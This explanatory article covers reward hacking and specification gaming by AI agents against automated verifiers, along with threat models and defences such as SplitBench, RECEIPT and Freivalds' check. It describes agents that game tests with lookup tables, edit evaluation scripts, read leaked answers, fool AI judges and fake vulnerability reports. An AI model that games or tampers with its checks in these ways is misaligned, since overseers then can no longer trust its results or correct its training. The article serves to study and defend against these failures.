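# How AI agents can game an automated verifier, and why the threat model assumes no honesty

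## The agent, the verifier and the gap between acceptance and intent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents now produce programs, mathematical proofs and reports faster than people can read them, so the people who set the tasks often leave the checking to another program, called a verifier. The verifier accepts the finished work, rejects it or gives it a score. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to train new ones. But a verifier sometimes accepts work that does not do what the people who set the task wanted, and developers cannot tell this from the verdict alone.

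*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by how they test a piece of work. Answer checkers compare a final answer with an answer key. Execution-based checkers run the work, as when a test suite calls a program or the proof checker Lean goes through a formal proof. Model-based verifiers are language models that read the work and judge it.

### A sorting function and three tests

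Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, smallest first. The verifier runs the function on three lists. It accepts the function if [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], [10, 9, 2] becomes [2, 9, 10], and an empty list stays empty.

The specification is the task as written, here the one-sentence request plus the three tests. The intent is what the person wants, including requirements nobody writes down because any programmer would take them for granted. For example, a number that occurs twice in the input should occur twice in the output, negative numbers should work, and a list of a million entries should not take a week to process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) observes that users often have only an implicit understanding of what they are asking for, which is part of why a complete specification is hard to write.

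If the agent hands in an ordinary sorting function, it passes. A function that sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers also passes, because none of the three test lists contains a repeat; given [2, 2, 1], it returns [1, 2]. So does a lookup table that stores the three test lists with their answers and returns any other list unchanged, although it does not sort at all. But if the agent writes a correct sorting function and names it `order_numbers`, the tests crash and the verifier rejects it, because the tests call `sort_list`, a name that wasn't in the request.

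The duplicate-dropping function could easily be an honest mistake, though the lookup table could hardly be one. This difference doesn't matter when judging a verifier. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in late 2025 that a valid measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. That seems right, since the person who installs the duplicate-dropping function has a broken function either way. Because accepted errors can include honest mistakes, counting them does not measure how often a model deliberately cheats.

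### Accepted work, correct work and accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses A for the set of all outputs that the verifier accepts and N for those it rejects. A splits into G, the correct work, and H, the accepted errors, or hacks. The ordinary sorting function belongs to G, and the duplicate-dropping function and the lookup table belong to H. An agent can produce outputs in H by searching for blind spots, exploiting ambiguity in the specification, or optimising something that only correlates with acceptance.

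Moya and colleagues assume for simplicity that the verifier never rejects correct work, so N contains only failures. Real verifiers do reject correct work, as the misnamed function shows, so in practice N also contains some correct work.

So a verifier can err in two directions. A false acceptance (a "false positive" in much of the literature) lets wrong work through, and a false rejection ("false negative") turns correct work away. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, gives the usual rates. The false-acceptance rate is the fraction of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the fraction of correct outputs that it rejects. With invented figures for a hundred attempts at the sorting task:

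| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the intent | 38 (G) | 2 | 40 |
| Fails the intent | 12 (H) | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 50 (A) | 50 (N) | 100 |

The false-acceptance rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, and the false-rejection rate is 2 out of 40, or 5%. Someone who uses the accepted programs cares instead about the hacked share, the fraction of A that lies in H, which is 12 out of 50, or 24%.

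The hacked share depends on the agent as well as the verifier, so a verifier has no single hacked share. If both error rates stay the same but a weaker agent gets only 20 programs right out of 100, the verifier accepts 19 correct programs and 16 wrong ones, and the hacked share rises to 46%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern on two programming benchmarks. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed a more thorough set of tests.

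Verifiers also differ in whether they tend to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based answer checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language-model verifier produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections. Test suites mostly err towards acceptance, because they check only the cases somebody thought to include.

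### How a verdict becomes optimisation pressure

Two common practices make even a few wrong programs in A more than a minor problem. One is repeated sampling, in which a developer draws many candidate solutions from a model and keeps one that the verifier accepts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied this method and cautioned that unit tests, which check only a program's behavior, can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated the method's limits. For the table above, assuming independent draws, Iyengar's formula gives a 38% chance of ending up with a correct sorting function after one draw and 74% after five. The chance never exceeds 76%, however many draws the developer makes, because 24% of what the verifier accepts is wrong.

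The other practice is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which uses the verdict as the training signal. The name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. For each task the model writes a group of answers, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers with above-average reward more likely. Suppose the model writes eight sorting functions and the verifier accepts three, one of them the lookup table. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each accepted function gets a training weight of about +1.3 and each rejected one about −0.8, so the lookup table gets the same weight as the two real sorting functions. More generally, Moya and colleagues point out that RLVR maximises the probability of landing in A without distinguishing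 between G and H. How much harm this does in practice is disputed. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, one that training only inherits the hacking the original model already did, and the other that training amplifies it.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers described this behaviour well before language models could act as agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "reward hacking" among five practical research problems. In its running example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. An agent could also exploit a software flaw in its own reward calculation. To the agent, the flaw is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works", so exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other. The paper argues that such cases share general causes, such as goals that the agent can observe only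 in part, and so shouldn't each be treated as one designer's mistake.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples, many from games and simulated robots, of what it defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled, hitting the same ones, instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a fault in the task, since the learning algorithm worked properly. They expected the problem to grow, because a better algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a poorer one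 would miss.

The sorting example has a real precedent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how GenProg, a program that repairs software by simulated evolution, was given a faulty sorting routine to fix. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the routine return an empty list every time, which the tests counted as having nothing out of order. The three tests above would catch this because they compare whole lists, but they miss the lookup table.

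Researchers now study the same behaviour in language-model agents. NIST attributes the renewed interest to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as programming. It also says that an agent that can write and run code has many more unintended ways to get a passing grade than earlier systems had.

### What a threat model states

Whether three tests are enough depends on what the agent can do to get past them. Security researchers set out their assumptions about an attacker in advance, in a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) says that a threat model states the conditions under which a defence should be secure and the guarantee it then gives. It argues that without one, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The paper is about attacks on machine-learning models such as image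 classifiers, but the parts of a threat model it lists (the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities) also apply to an agent facing a verifier. For the agent, it helps to divide capabilities into access and number of attempts, and to state which parts of the system the designer trusts.

The agent's goal is acceptance, and a program in H serves that goal as well as a program in G. The agent need not aim to cause harm or even to save effort. An attacker therefore looks for false acceptances, much as the defenders in Carlini and colleagues' malware example may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A verifier is called sound if it withstands every agent with this goal, except with a small stated probability.

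Agents differ in how much they know about the verifier. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls attackers black-box if they know little or nothing about the system, white-box if they know all of it, and grey-box if they fall in between. An agent that has never seen the three sorting tests can only guess that they use short lists of positive numbers, and neglect other inputs. If it has seen one of the tests, perhaps because the published benchmark ended up in its training data, it can tailor its code more closely to them. If it can read the test file, it can write the lookup table in a minute.

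Security practice tends to make pessimistic assumptions about the attacker. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography, a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and should rely on a small secret. Carlini and colleagues add that the secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Three fixed lists are a poor secret because they stay the same between submissions and each verdict can leak information about them. Random lists that the verifier draws afresh for every run are much better. They defeat the lookup table, and they catch the duplicate-dropping function as soon as a list contains a repeat.

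Access matters as much as knowledge. An agent with the least access submits only the text of one function. Even then, the verifier usually has to run the function, and *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the agent therefore keeps acting through its code after it has stopped working. For example, a function that prints a fake success message can fool a verifier that takes its verdict from the printed log. An agent that works in the same environment as the tests can also change the expected answers or replace the test-running program with one that always reports success.

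Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a grading framework that separates running the code from judging the result. In the sorting case, an isolated environment would receive [3, 1, 2] and return a list, and a trusted program elsewhere would compare that list with [1, 2, 3]. They used AI agents to convert tasks from two coding benchmarks to this design and to write 429 attacks on the conversions. The benchmarks' original graders accepted 230 of the attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. Houlamy and colleagues admitted only conversions that rejected all their attacks, which guaranteed SplitBench's zero, so only the original graders' result is informative.

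Some agents can also query the verifier by submitting work, seeing the verdict and trying again. Ray shows that such an agent does not need to read the verifier's code to find an exploit. In one experiment, a simple search tried out answers on deliberately faulty verifiers. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. Ray planted the bugs and fixed the pool of candidate answers beforehand, so the speed would not carry over to a carefully built verifier, but the mechanism would. Detailed feedback also helps the agent. A bare rejection gives the agent that sorts badly very little information, whereas an error message reading "expected [2, 9, 10]" gives it an entry for its lookup table.

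Even without useful feedback, an agent is more likely to get a wrong program accepted the more attempts it gets. If an agent cannot write a correct sorting program, but each wrong one has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% after 20 attempts and above 99% after 100. A false-acceptance rate therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

Houlamy and colleagues trust the software that isolates one environment from another, their own framework, and the people who wrote the benchmark's tasks and tests. They do not trust any environment in which the agent's code has run. Similarly, in *BenchShield*, a system that monitors agent evaluations for reward hacking, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) trust the host machine and their own monitoring components, and treat the agent, its workspace and any code it invokes as the adversary.

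The threat model of Houlamy and colleagues excludes weak acceptance conditions, which they consider the task author's responsibility. Zheng and colleagues likewise do not try to show that a grading procedure captures human intent. This is a reasonable division of labour for a security design, but it does not address much of H. When Houlamy and colleagues ran adversarial agents on the converted tasks, most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench. The duplicate-dropping function needs no secret knowledge, tampering or second attempt, so even a perfectly isolated grader with the same three tests would accept it.

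## The ways an agent can win acceptance without doing the task

The lookup table and the duplicate-dropping function both pass the three sorting tests, but the tests need a different fix for each. The lookup table clearly doesn't sort, so a few extra tests would catch it. To test for dropped duplicates, someone must first notice that the request never mentioned duplicates and decide that they matter.

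Let S be the set of all work that satisfies the specification as written, whether or not the verifier checks every requirement. As before, A is the set of all work the verifier accepts. An accepted error outside S comes from a blind spot, since the verifier accepted work that violates the specification. If the error is inside S, it comes from specification ambiguity, because the work meets the specification as written but isn't what people wanted.

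In proxy optimisation, the agent increases some feature that correlates with acceptance, and keeps increasing it after the feature no longer correlates with quality. This describes how the agent arrives at an error, so the error can fall on either side of S. An agent that tampers with the verifier changes A itself, so that the verifier accepts work it would otherwise reject.

| Function handed in | Accepted | Satisfies the written task | Meets the intent | Route |
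|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sort | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Lookup table | Yes | No | No | Blind spot |
| Correct sort that needs a week for a million entries | Yes | Yes | No | Ambiguity |
| Function that returns nothing, after the agent has replaced the test-running program | Only after the change | No | No | Tampering |

The duplicate-dropping function has no row because whether it belongs in S depends on what "sort" means. A computer scientist would say that sorting rearranges a list without losing anything, which puts the function outside S. Someone who reads the request as "give me these numbers in order" would put it inside.

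This classification is specific to this reference, and others divide the methods differently. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers running reinforcement learning in practice, lists three conditions for a reliable programmatic verifier: the check must run correctly, its acceptance conditions must capture the task, and the agent must be unable to interfere with it. Blind spots and ambiguity both violate the second condition. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) similarly distinguishes interfering with the check from exploiting its implicit assumptions about correctness. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate gaming a training signal from breaking the intended constraints of an environment. BenchJack, a system that audits benchmarks by attacking them, uses eight classes of flaw. Blind spots and ambiguity are separate categories here because whoever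 wrote the verifier can repair a blind spot, but only whoever set the task can say what an ambiguous sentence should have meant.

An agent can take any of these routes deliberately or unintentionally. A language model may read the tests, work out what they don't check and write its answer accordingly. Exploits can also arise unintentionally, because training, repeated sampling and simulated evolution produce varied outputs and keep whatever passes, including outputs that pass for the wrong reason. Deliberate exploitation often leaves a plan in the agent's transcript, but a monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning will miss exploits that arise through selection, because they leave no plan.

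### Blind spots

An agent looking for a blind spot works out what the verifier checks, produces something that passes those checks and ignores the rest of the task. The only access it needs is the ability to submit work. If it can read the checks, one attempt may be enough. Otherwise it has to infer them from the verifier's verdicts, and repeated attempts make up for not knowing the checks, as they did in Ray's search experiment.

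An agent can also exploit partial knowledge of the answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate case from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The agent had to derive a long string of characters from an image, and the user had disclosed the first six. The agent made up a constant that nothing in the task justified, so that a chain of computations would produce those six characters. It submitted the result and received credit.

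*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cruder blind spot, which selection during training was enough to find. The researchers were training a model with an AI judge that compared each answer with a reference solution. The model's answers collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), typically an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it, and the judge consistently marked them correct. Answers that short leave little room for the model to plan a deception. When the researchers tested the same judge directly, it accepted a lone colon as correct 49% of the time on one set of questions.

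When an agent exploits a blind spot, its work usually does better on the verifier's own cases than on new ones. The lookup table would fail on almost any new list. If the work is a program, its code may also reveal the exploit through stored answers or branches that only a test would reach.

The fix should be made in the verifier. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. Judges trained on the combined set accepted almost none of the empty openers and stray symbols in their tests. The test openers did not occur in the added training data, so the judges had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But the added data covered only one family of bad answers, which the researchers knew of only because a training run had collapsed.

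It is better to find such answers before training starts. Ray recommends fuzzing the verifier first, which means feeding it large numbers of automatically generated bad answers to see which ones pass. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes repeated rounds in which one AI agent attacks the verifier and another patches it. Once a patch is accepted, the patched verifier becomes the next target. A patch that is too strict could make the verifier reject good work, so the procedure replays known legitimate solutions after each patch and has an agent solve the task from scratch.

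### Ambiguity in the specification

An agent can exploit an ambiguity by satisfying the easiest reading that the written task allows. It may need only the text of the task, and does not have to see the tests, share a machine with the verifier or try twice. For example, an agent asked to sort a list could choose a method that is too slow to be useful on long lists but still meets the request as written.

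Evolutionary search can also produce programs that satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment with GenProg, a program-repair system, in which researchers limited each candidate program's processor time to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so stayed within the limit.

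A subtler case arises in inductive reasoning, where a model must find the rule behind a set of labelled examples. In the formal version of the task, a hypothesis counts as correct if it covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A model can meet this standard by listing the positive examples, without finding any rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* treats this as exploiting the verifier's notion of correctness. It counters the exploit by rewriting the problem in a logically equivalent form and checking whether the answer still holds, because a genuine rule will still hold but a list of particular examples may not.

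Ambiguity leaves the least evidence of any route. More tests derived from the same text won't reveal the problem, because the work satisfies the text. For the same reason, even a perfect checker, with A and S exactly the same set, would eliminate blind spots but leave every ambiguity. Usually somebody who knows the intent has to look at the result and object. The fix is to write down the missing requirement (here, a time limit for long lists) and then check it.

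Breaking the letter of a task can also be harmless. In another case from Luo and colleagues, an agent wrote all seven tests that a task called for, and they worked, but it put them in a new file instead of the existing one named in the scoring rubric. The verifier gave full credit. The work lies outside S, but it isn't an accepted error if nobody minds which file the tests are in. Luo and colleagues counted it as an "unearned" pass but not as reward hacking, which they applied only when there was evidence of a concrete mechanism, a deliberate choice and relevance to the grade. Those conditions make sense for judging an agent's conduct, but a verifier that misses the wrong file here would also miss it in a case where the file mattered.

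### Proxy optimisation and Goodhart's law

Suppose the person who wants a sorting function adds an AI judge that reads the code and scores it. Well-commented programs have usually worked, so the judge has learned to favour comments. Training against this judge makes the agent's comments longer. At first the code may improve too, since explaining a method can help a model get it right. Eventually the agent submits a function that doesn't sort, with long, confident comments.

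An agent can learn to do this without knowing that comments matter, or even that there is a judge, as long as training or search gives it enough scored attempts. In reinforcement learning experiments on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned in some search tasks to put strings of increasingly complex code into its outputs, until they overwhelmed the AI judge and it accepted wrong work. The researchers fixed this by adding a general check on style. The finished output exploited a blind spot, but the gradual increase in complexity is typical of proxy optimisation.

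An agent can also exploit a verifier that averages. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) considers a verifier that examines the reasons an agent gives for its answer and averages the results. If three of five reasons hold up, the score is 60%. The agent can raise it to 100% by leaving out the other two, without reasoning any better. If the agent can query the verifier before submitting, it can find out which reasons to leave out. The paper warns that a verifier may be open to such gaming even if none appears, because its score may have had too little weight in the overall reward to affect what the agent did.

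Economists and statisticians call the general problem Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can defeat the goal behind it. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates them with basketball.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and the hardest to avoid. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also favors candidates with high noise. Height helps in basketball, but the best player may be 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves centered on zero with equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Picking the highest-scoring candidate is still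 sensible, as long as nobody takes its score as a measure of its true quality.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. Manheim and Garrabrant give two explanations. People may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary cases, or the extreme cases may work differently, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

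Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball because basketball players are tall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned judge may reward length, and optimising against that judge yields longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant's test is whether the problem goes away when one picks among existing candidates instead of changing them. By that test, repeated sampling avoids causal Goodhart but RLVR does not, because training changes the model until its answers have the rewarded feature. The scaling-laws paper uses the term more loosely and applies it to selection as well.

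In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits someone's reliance on a proxy. For example, if teams select players by height, aspiring professionals might lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects in this category, named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their model, the regulator uses an incentive to add its own metric to the agent's existing goals, much as a developer does in RLVR. The agent therefore needn't start with a hostile aim, because the developer's reward can give it a conflicting one. According to the scaling-laws paper, adversarial effects were not expected from the models of 2022 because they were too weak to carry out such strategies. But an agent that reads a test file and writes code to fit it is already doing something similar.

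Manheim and Garrabrant say that the four forms often occur together, so assigning a failure to just one can be artificial. The categories are more useful for choosing repairs. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests countering regressional error with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's, so that one can guide the optimisation and the other can estimate the true result. Held-out tests do this, and they also give the clearest sign of proxy optimisation, which is that the score being optimised rises while the independent one stalls or falls. A developer can counter extremal error by settling for a high score instead of the highest obtainable. Before deliberately changing a feature, a developer should check that it causes the quality in question. Keeping the proxy secret may hold off an adversary, although Garrabrant doubts that this would work against one far more capable than its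 overseers.

### Tampering with the verifier

What a verifier accepts depends on its code, the files it reads and the machine it runs on. An agent that can alter any of these can enlarge A to include whatever it has already written. For example, it could edit the expected answers in the sorting tests. The agent needs some kind of write access and enough knowledge to find the right file, and one attempt is often enough.

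*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes merely gaming a reward function. An agent can change the function that computes the reward, or it can corrupt the information about the world that the function receives. In the paper's terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase its observed reward. Tampering therefore belongs in the threat model whenever the agent, or code it has written, can reach the verifier, its inputs or the recorded verdict. A coding agent that shares a workspace with its tests has such a path, while a model that returns a number to an answer checker on another machine does not.

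An agent doesn't have to be clever to win acceptance without doing the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which researchers scored evolved programs by how closely their output matched target files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring function gave full marks to it and all the other programs.

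An agent can win acceptance by changing the checker or by reading the answers, and the two attacks require different defences. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested both in a setting where agents train machine-learning models. A scripted attacker tried to alter the evaluation script and to read the held-out test data, and with no defences in place it succeeded at both in every run. Computing the score with a clean outside copy of the script stopped the tampering but not the leak, while blocking access to the test data stopped the leak but not the tampering. Using both defences stopped both attacks. The perfect rates are unsurprising, since each defence targeted a known attack. In ordinary runs, where the prompt said nothing about cheating, agents changed how the score was computed or reported in half of the episodes and never touched the test data during training.

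Tampering leaves the best evidence of any route, provided someone recorded the original state. Atinafu and Cohen compared a digital fingerprint of the evaluation script before and after the run, logged which files the agent opened, and compared the reported score with one from a clean copy. They were right to treat a score mismatch alone as inconclusive, because in control runs where no agent edited anything, scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 runs for one model and 4 of 120 for the other.

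The standard fix is to check the work outside the agent's workspace, as SplitBench does. Leaks are harder to prevent. Luo and colleagues repaired one programming task by cutting off access to a protected solution in the project's version history, and the old exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the withheld test was still elsewhere on the machine, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts.

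Leaked answers are also hard to classify. An agent that copies the official fix from a project's history may submit good code. That is correct work if the goal is to fix the bug, but if the goal is to measure whether the agent can fix bugs, it is an accepted error that lies inside S unless the written rules forbid looking at the history.

### RECEIPT: three ways around a browser check

*RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these routes, all encountered in one project to have an agent find cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws in web applications. In an XSS attack, the attacker gets a website to pass on a malicious script, which then runs in another user's browser. The agent backs up each claim with a proof of concept, a small demonstration attack. The natural check is to replay the demonstration in a real browser and see whether the script runs.

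The browser check was adequate for older scanners, which could only use a website from the outside. Lyu and colleagues also gave their agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, each application's source code, a command line and the passwords to its accounts. On 27 applications, the agent reported 111 flaws that passed the check. Only 10 were real, and in the other 101 cases (91%) the agent had gamed the check.

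In some of the false reports, the agent had contaminated the application by writing the script directly into the database, or by editing the source code to create the flaw it then "found". Since the verifier examines the application, this tampers with the verifier's inputs.

The agent also triggered the signal itself, bypassing the application and using browser automation to run the script in the tab the verifier was watching. This is tampering if it counts as reaching into the verifier's browser from outside. But if the rules allow browser automation as part of a demonstration, it is a blind spot, because the agent altered nothing and the verifier still accepted a submission that contains no attack. The same question arises whenever a verifier runs code that the agent wrote.

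In the remaining cases, the script did pass through the application, but the attacker or the victim was the wrong person. For example, the agent logged in as an administrator, whom the application trusts to add custom HTML, and added a script. In other cases, the script ran only in the attacker's own browser, where it harms nobody else. If the prompt's request for XSS vulnerabilities leaves open who must attack whom, these cases seem best described as ambiguity. A security specialist would reply that XSS by definition needs an untrusted attacker and a separate victim, and call them a blind spot.

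All three are forms of proxy optimisation. A running script was good evidence of a flaw until the agent had ways to make one run without finding a flaw.

Lyu and colleagues derive three requirements for a trustworthy verifier. It must be execution-grounded, which means it observes the script running in a real browser rather than relying on the agent's opinion. It must be tamper-resistant, which requires isolating the check from the agent and limiting what the agent may submit, so that the agent can't fabricate the signal. It must also establish that the flaw is attacker-exploitable, meaning that a realistic attacker can supply the script and a victim's browser runs it.

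Their system, RECEIPT, replays each demonstration in a fresh copy of the application. The attacker's half may contain any code, but it runs on a separate machine that can only send web requests. The victim's half may contain only ordinary actions such as clicking and scrolling. RECEIPT logs the victim in itself and changes the passwords of more privileged accounts, so those that the agent learned while exploring no longer work. It accepts the finding if a script in the victim's browser calls a particular function with a secret that RECEIPT generated for that attempt. Lyu and colleagues added these measures one at a time:

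| Verifier | Reports accepted | Real flaws | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Browser signal | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| + fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| + limits on the demonstration | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| + enforced roles | 14 | 14 | 100% |

The drop from 45% to 9% came when an objective signal replaced the agent's opinion. The number of real flaws doubled because the agent no longer fooled itself into stopping early, but false reports rose from 6 to 101 because the agent could satisfy the signal without finding a real flaw. Each later measure removed false reports without reducing the number of real ones, so the added strictness apparently did little harm in this sample. The reduction at each step doesn't show how many false reports relied on the route it closed, because the measures were cumulative and an agent that finds one route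 closed can switch to another.

The perfect score in the last row depends on correctly deciding who counts as an attacker and who as a victim in each application. Lyu and colleagues fixed these roles before each run, taking them from the project's security documentation where they could, and acknowledge that a wrong assignment could let false claims through. Their manual check of the accepted reports used the same roles, so it would not have exposed such a mistake.

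## Why the agent is not assumed to be honest

An honest agent would not hand in a lookup table as a sorting function, or would at least admit to it. So a developer might hope to choose an agent that doesn't cheat and keep the simple verifier. People who design verifiers for untrusted work usually leave honesty out of their assumptions all the same. Their argument has four premises:

1. A verifier exists to settle whether the work is good, so it can't take the agent's word for that.
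2. Selection for acceptance favours whatever the verifier accepts, with or without any intent on the agent's part.
3. Dispositions differ between models and training runs, and good behaviour does not reveal them.
4. A guarantee that holds against every agent also holds for honest ones.

The verifier's guarantee should hold whether or not the agent is honest. This requirement does not imply that the agent is dishonest, or even that dishonesty is likely.

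### How well the premises hold up

Suppose the agent reports that its sorting function handles repeated numbers. The tests would be unnecessary if the developer already had good reason to believe such reports, but without that reason the report can't replace a test. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that an untrusted system's messages are useful only as far as the verifier can check them independently. Evidence of honesty can come from elsewhere, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a good record, but somebody had to check that record. Honesty would also not be enough, since a perfectly honest agent could write the duplicate-dropping function without ever thinking of repeated numbers.

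*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the premise about selection. It argues that a plan to let AI agents do more and more AI safety research could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no agent is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Review removes only the errors that reviewers notice. If an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, then 45 of the 50 surviving errors are subtle. Training agents on reviewers' approval also favours subtle errors, because it rewards reports whose errors the reviewers missed.

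Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research goes through a similar filter. They expect the effect to be worse with agents because training optimises agents more heavily for approval, their mistakes may not resemble human ones, and copies of an agent share the same weights and so tend to err together. They give arguments for this but no measurements. Selection can also only spread errors that agents make.

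Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. A clean record would be limited evidence of a better disposition. If an agent completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without cheating, its developers can be about 95% confident that it cheats on fewer than 1% of tasks of that kind. They learn much less about tasks with a blind spot that those 300 lacked, or about the next version of the model. For the gravest risks, they can't collect such a record, because nobody can safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does.

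The last premise is true by logic alone, but it guarantees less than it may seem to. A verifier that rejects everything never accepts an error from any agent, but it is useless to honest agents, who also need it to accept correct work.

### Soundness and completeness

Complexity theorists worked out both properties in the 1980s for interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The prover corresponds to the agent. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, use such protocols to test AI agents. Their definitions amount to this, with ε_c and ε_s as small error probabilities:

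- *Completeness*: there is an agent P such that, for every true claim x, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- *Soundness*: for every agent P and every false claim x, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε_s.

Completeness requires only that some agent can succeed. In Shu and colleagues' benchmark, every claim is true and a capable enough agent could prove it, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 62 of the 100 tasks on average within the time and tool limits.

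Soundness covers every agent, including one that has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code. The probability in the definition comes only from the verifier's random choices during the check. The definition uses no distribution over agents or tasks, so nobody has to estimate how often agents cheat. The agent may know everything except those random choices, which are the kind of small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows.

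A "false claim" here is one that doesn't satisfy the formal statement. Soundness therefore limits the verifier's blind spots but doesn't fix an ambiguous specification, and it assumes that the agent can't tamper with the verifier.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose an agent claims to have multiplied two n × n matrices, A and B, and submits the result C. The verifier could multiply A and B again, but the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check. The verifier picks a random vector t of n zeros and ones, then compares A(Bt) with Ct. Each of the three matrix-vector products takes only n² multiplications. If C is correct, the two results are always equal, so a correct answer always passes.

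For example, let A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 2], with a semicolon between rows. The correct product is [4 4; 10 8], but the agent submits C = [4 4; 10 9]. If t is (1, 1), then A(Bt) is (8, 18) and Ct is (8, 19), so the verifier rejects. If t is (1, 0), both are (4, 10), so it accepts. The verifier accepts the wrong product for two of the four possible vectors, the ones with a zero in second place.

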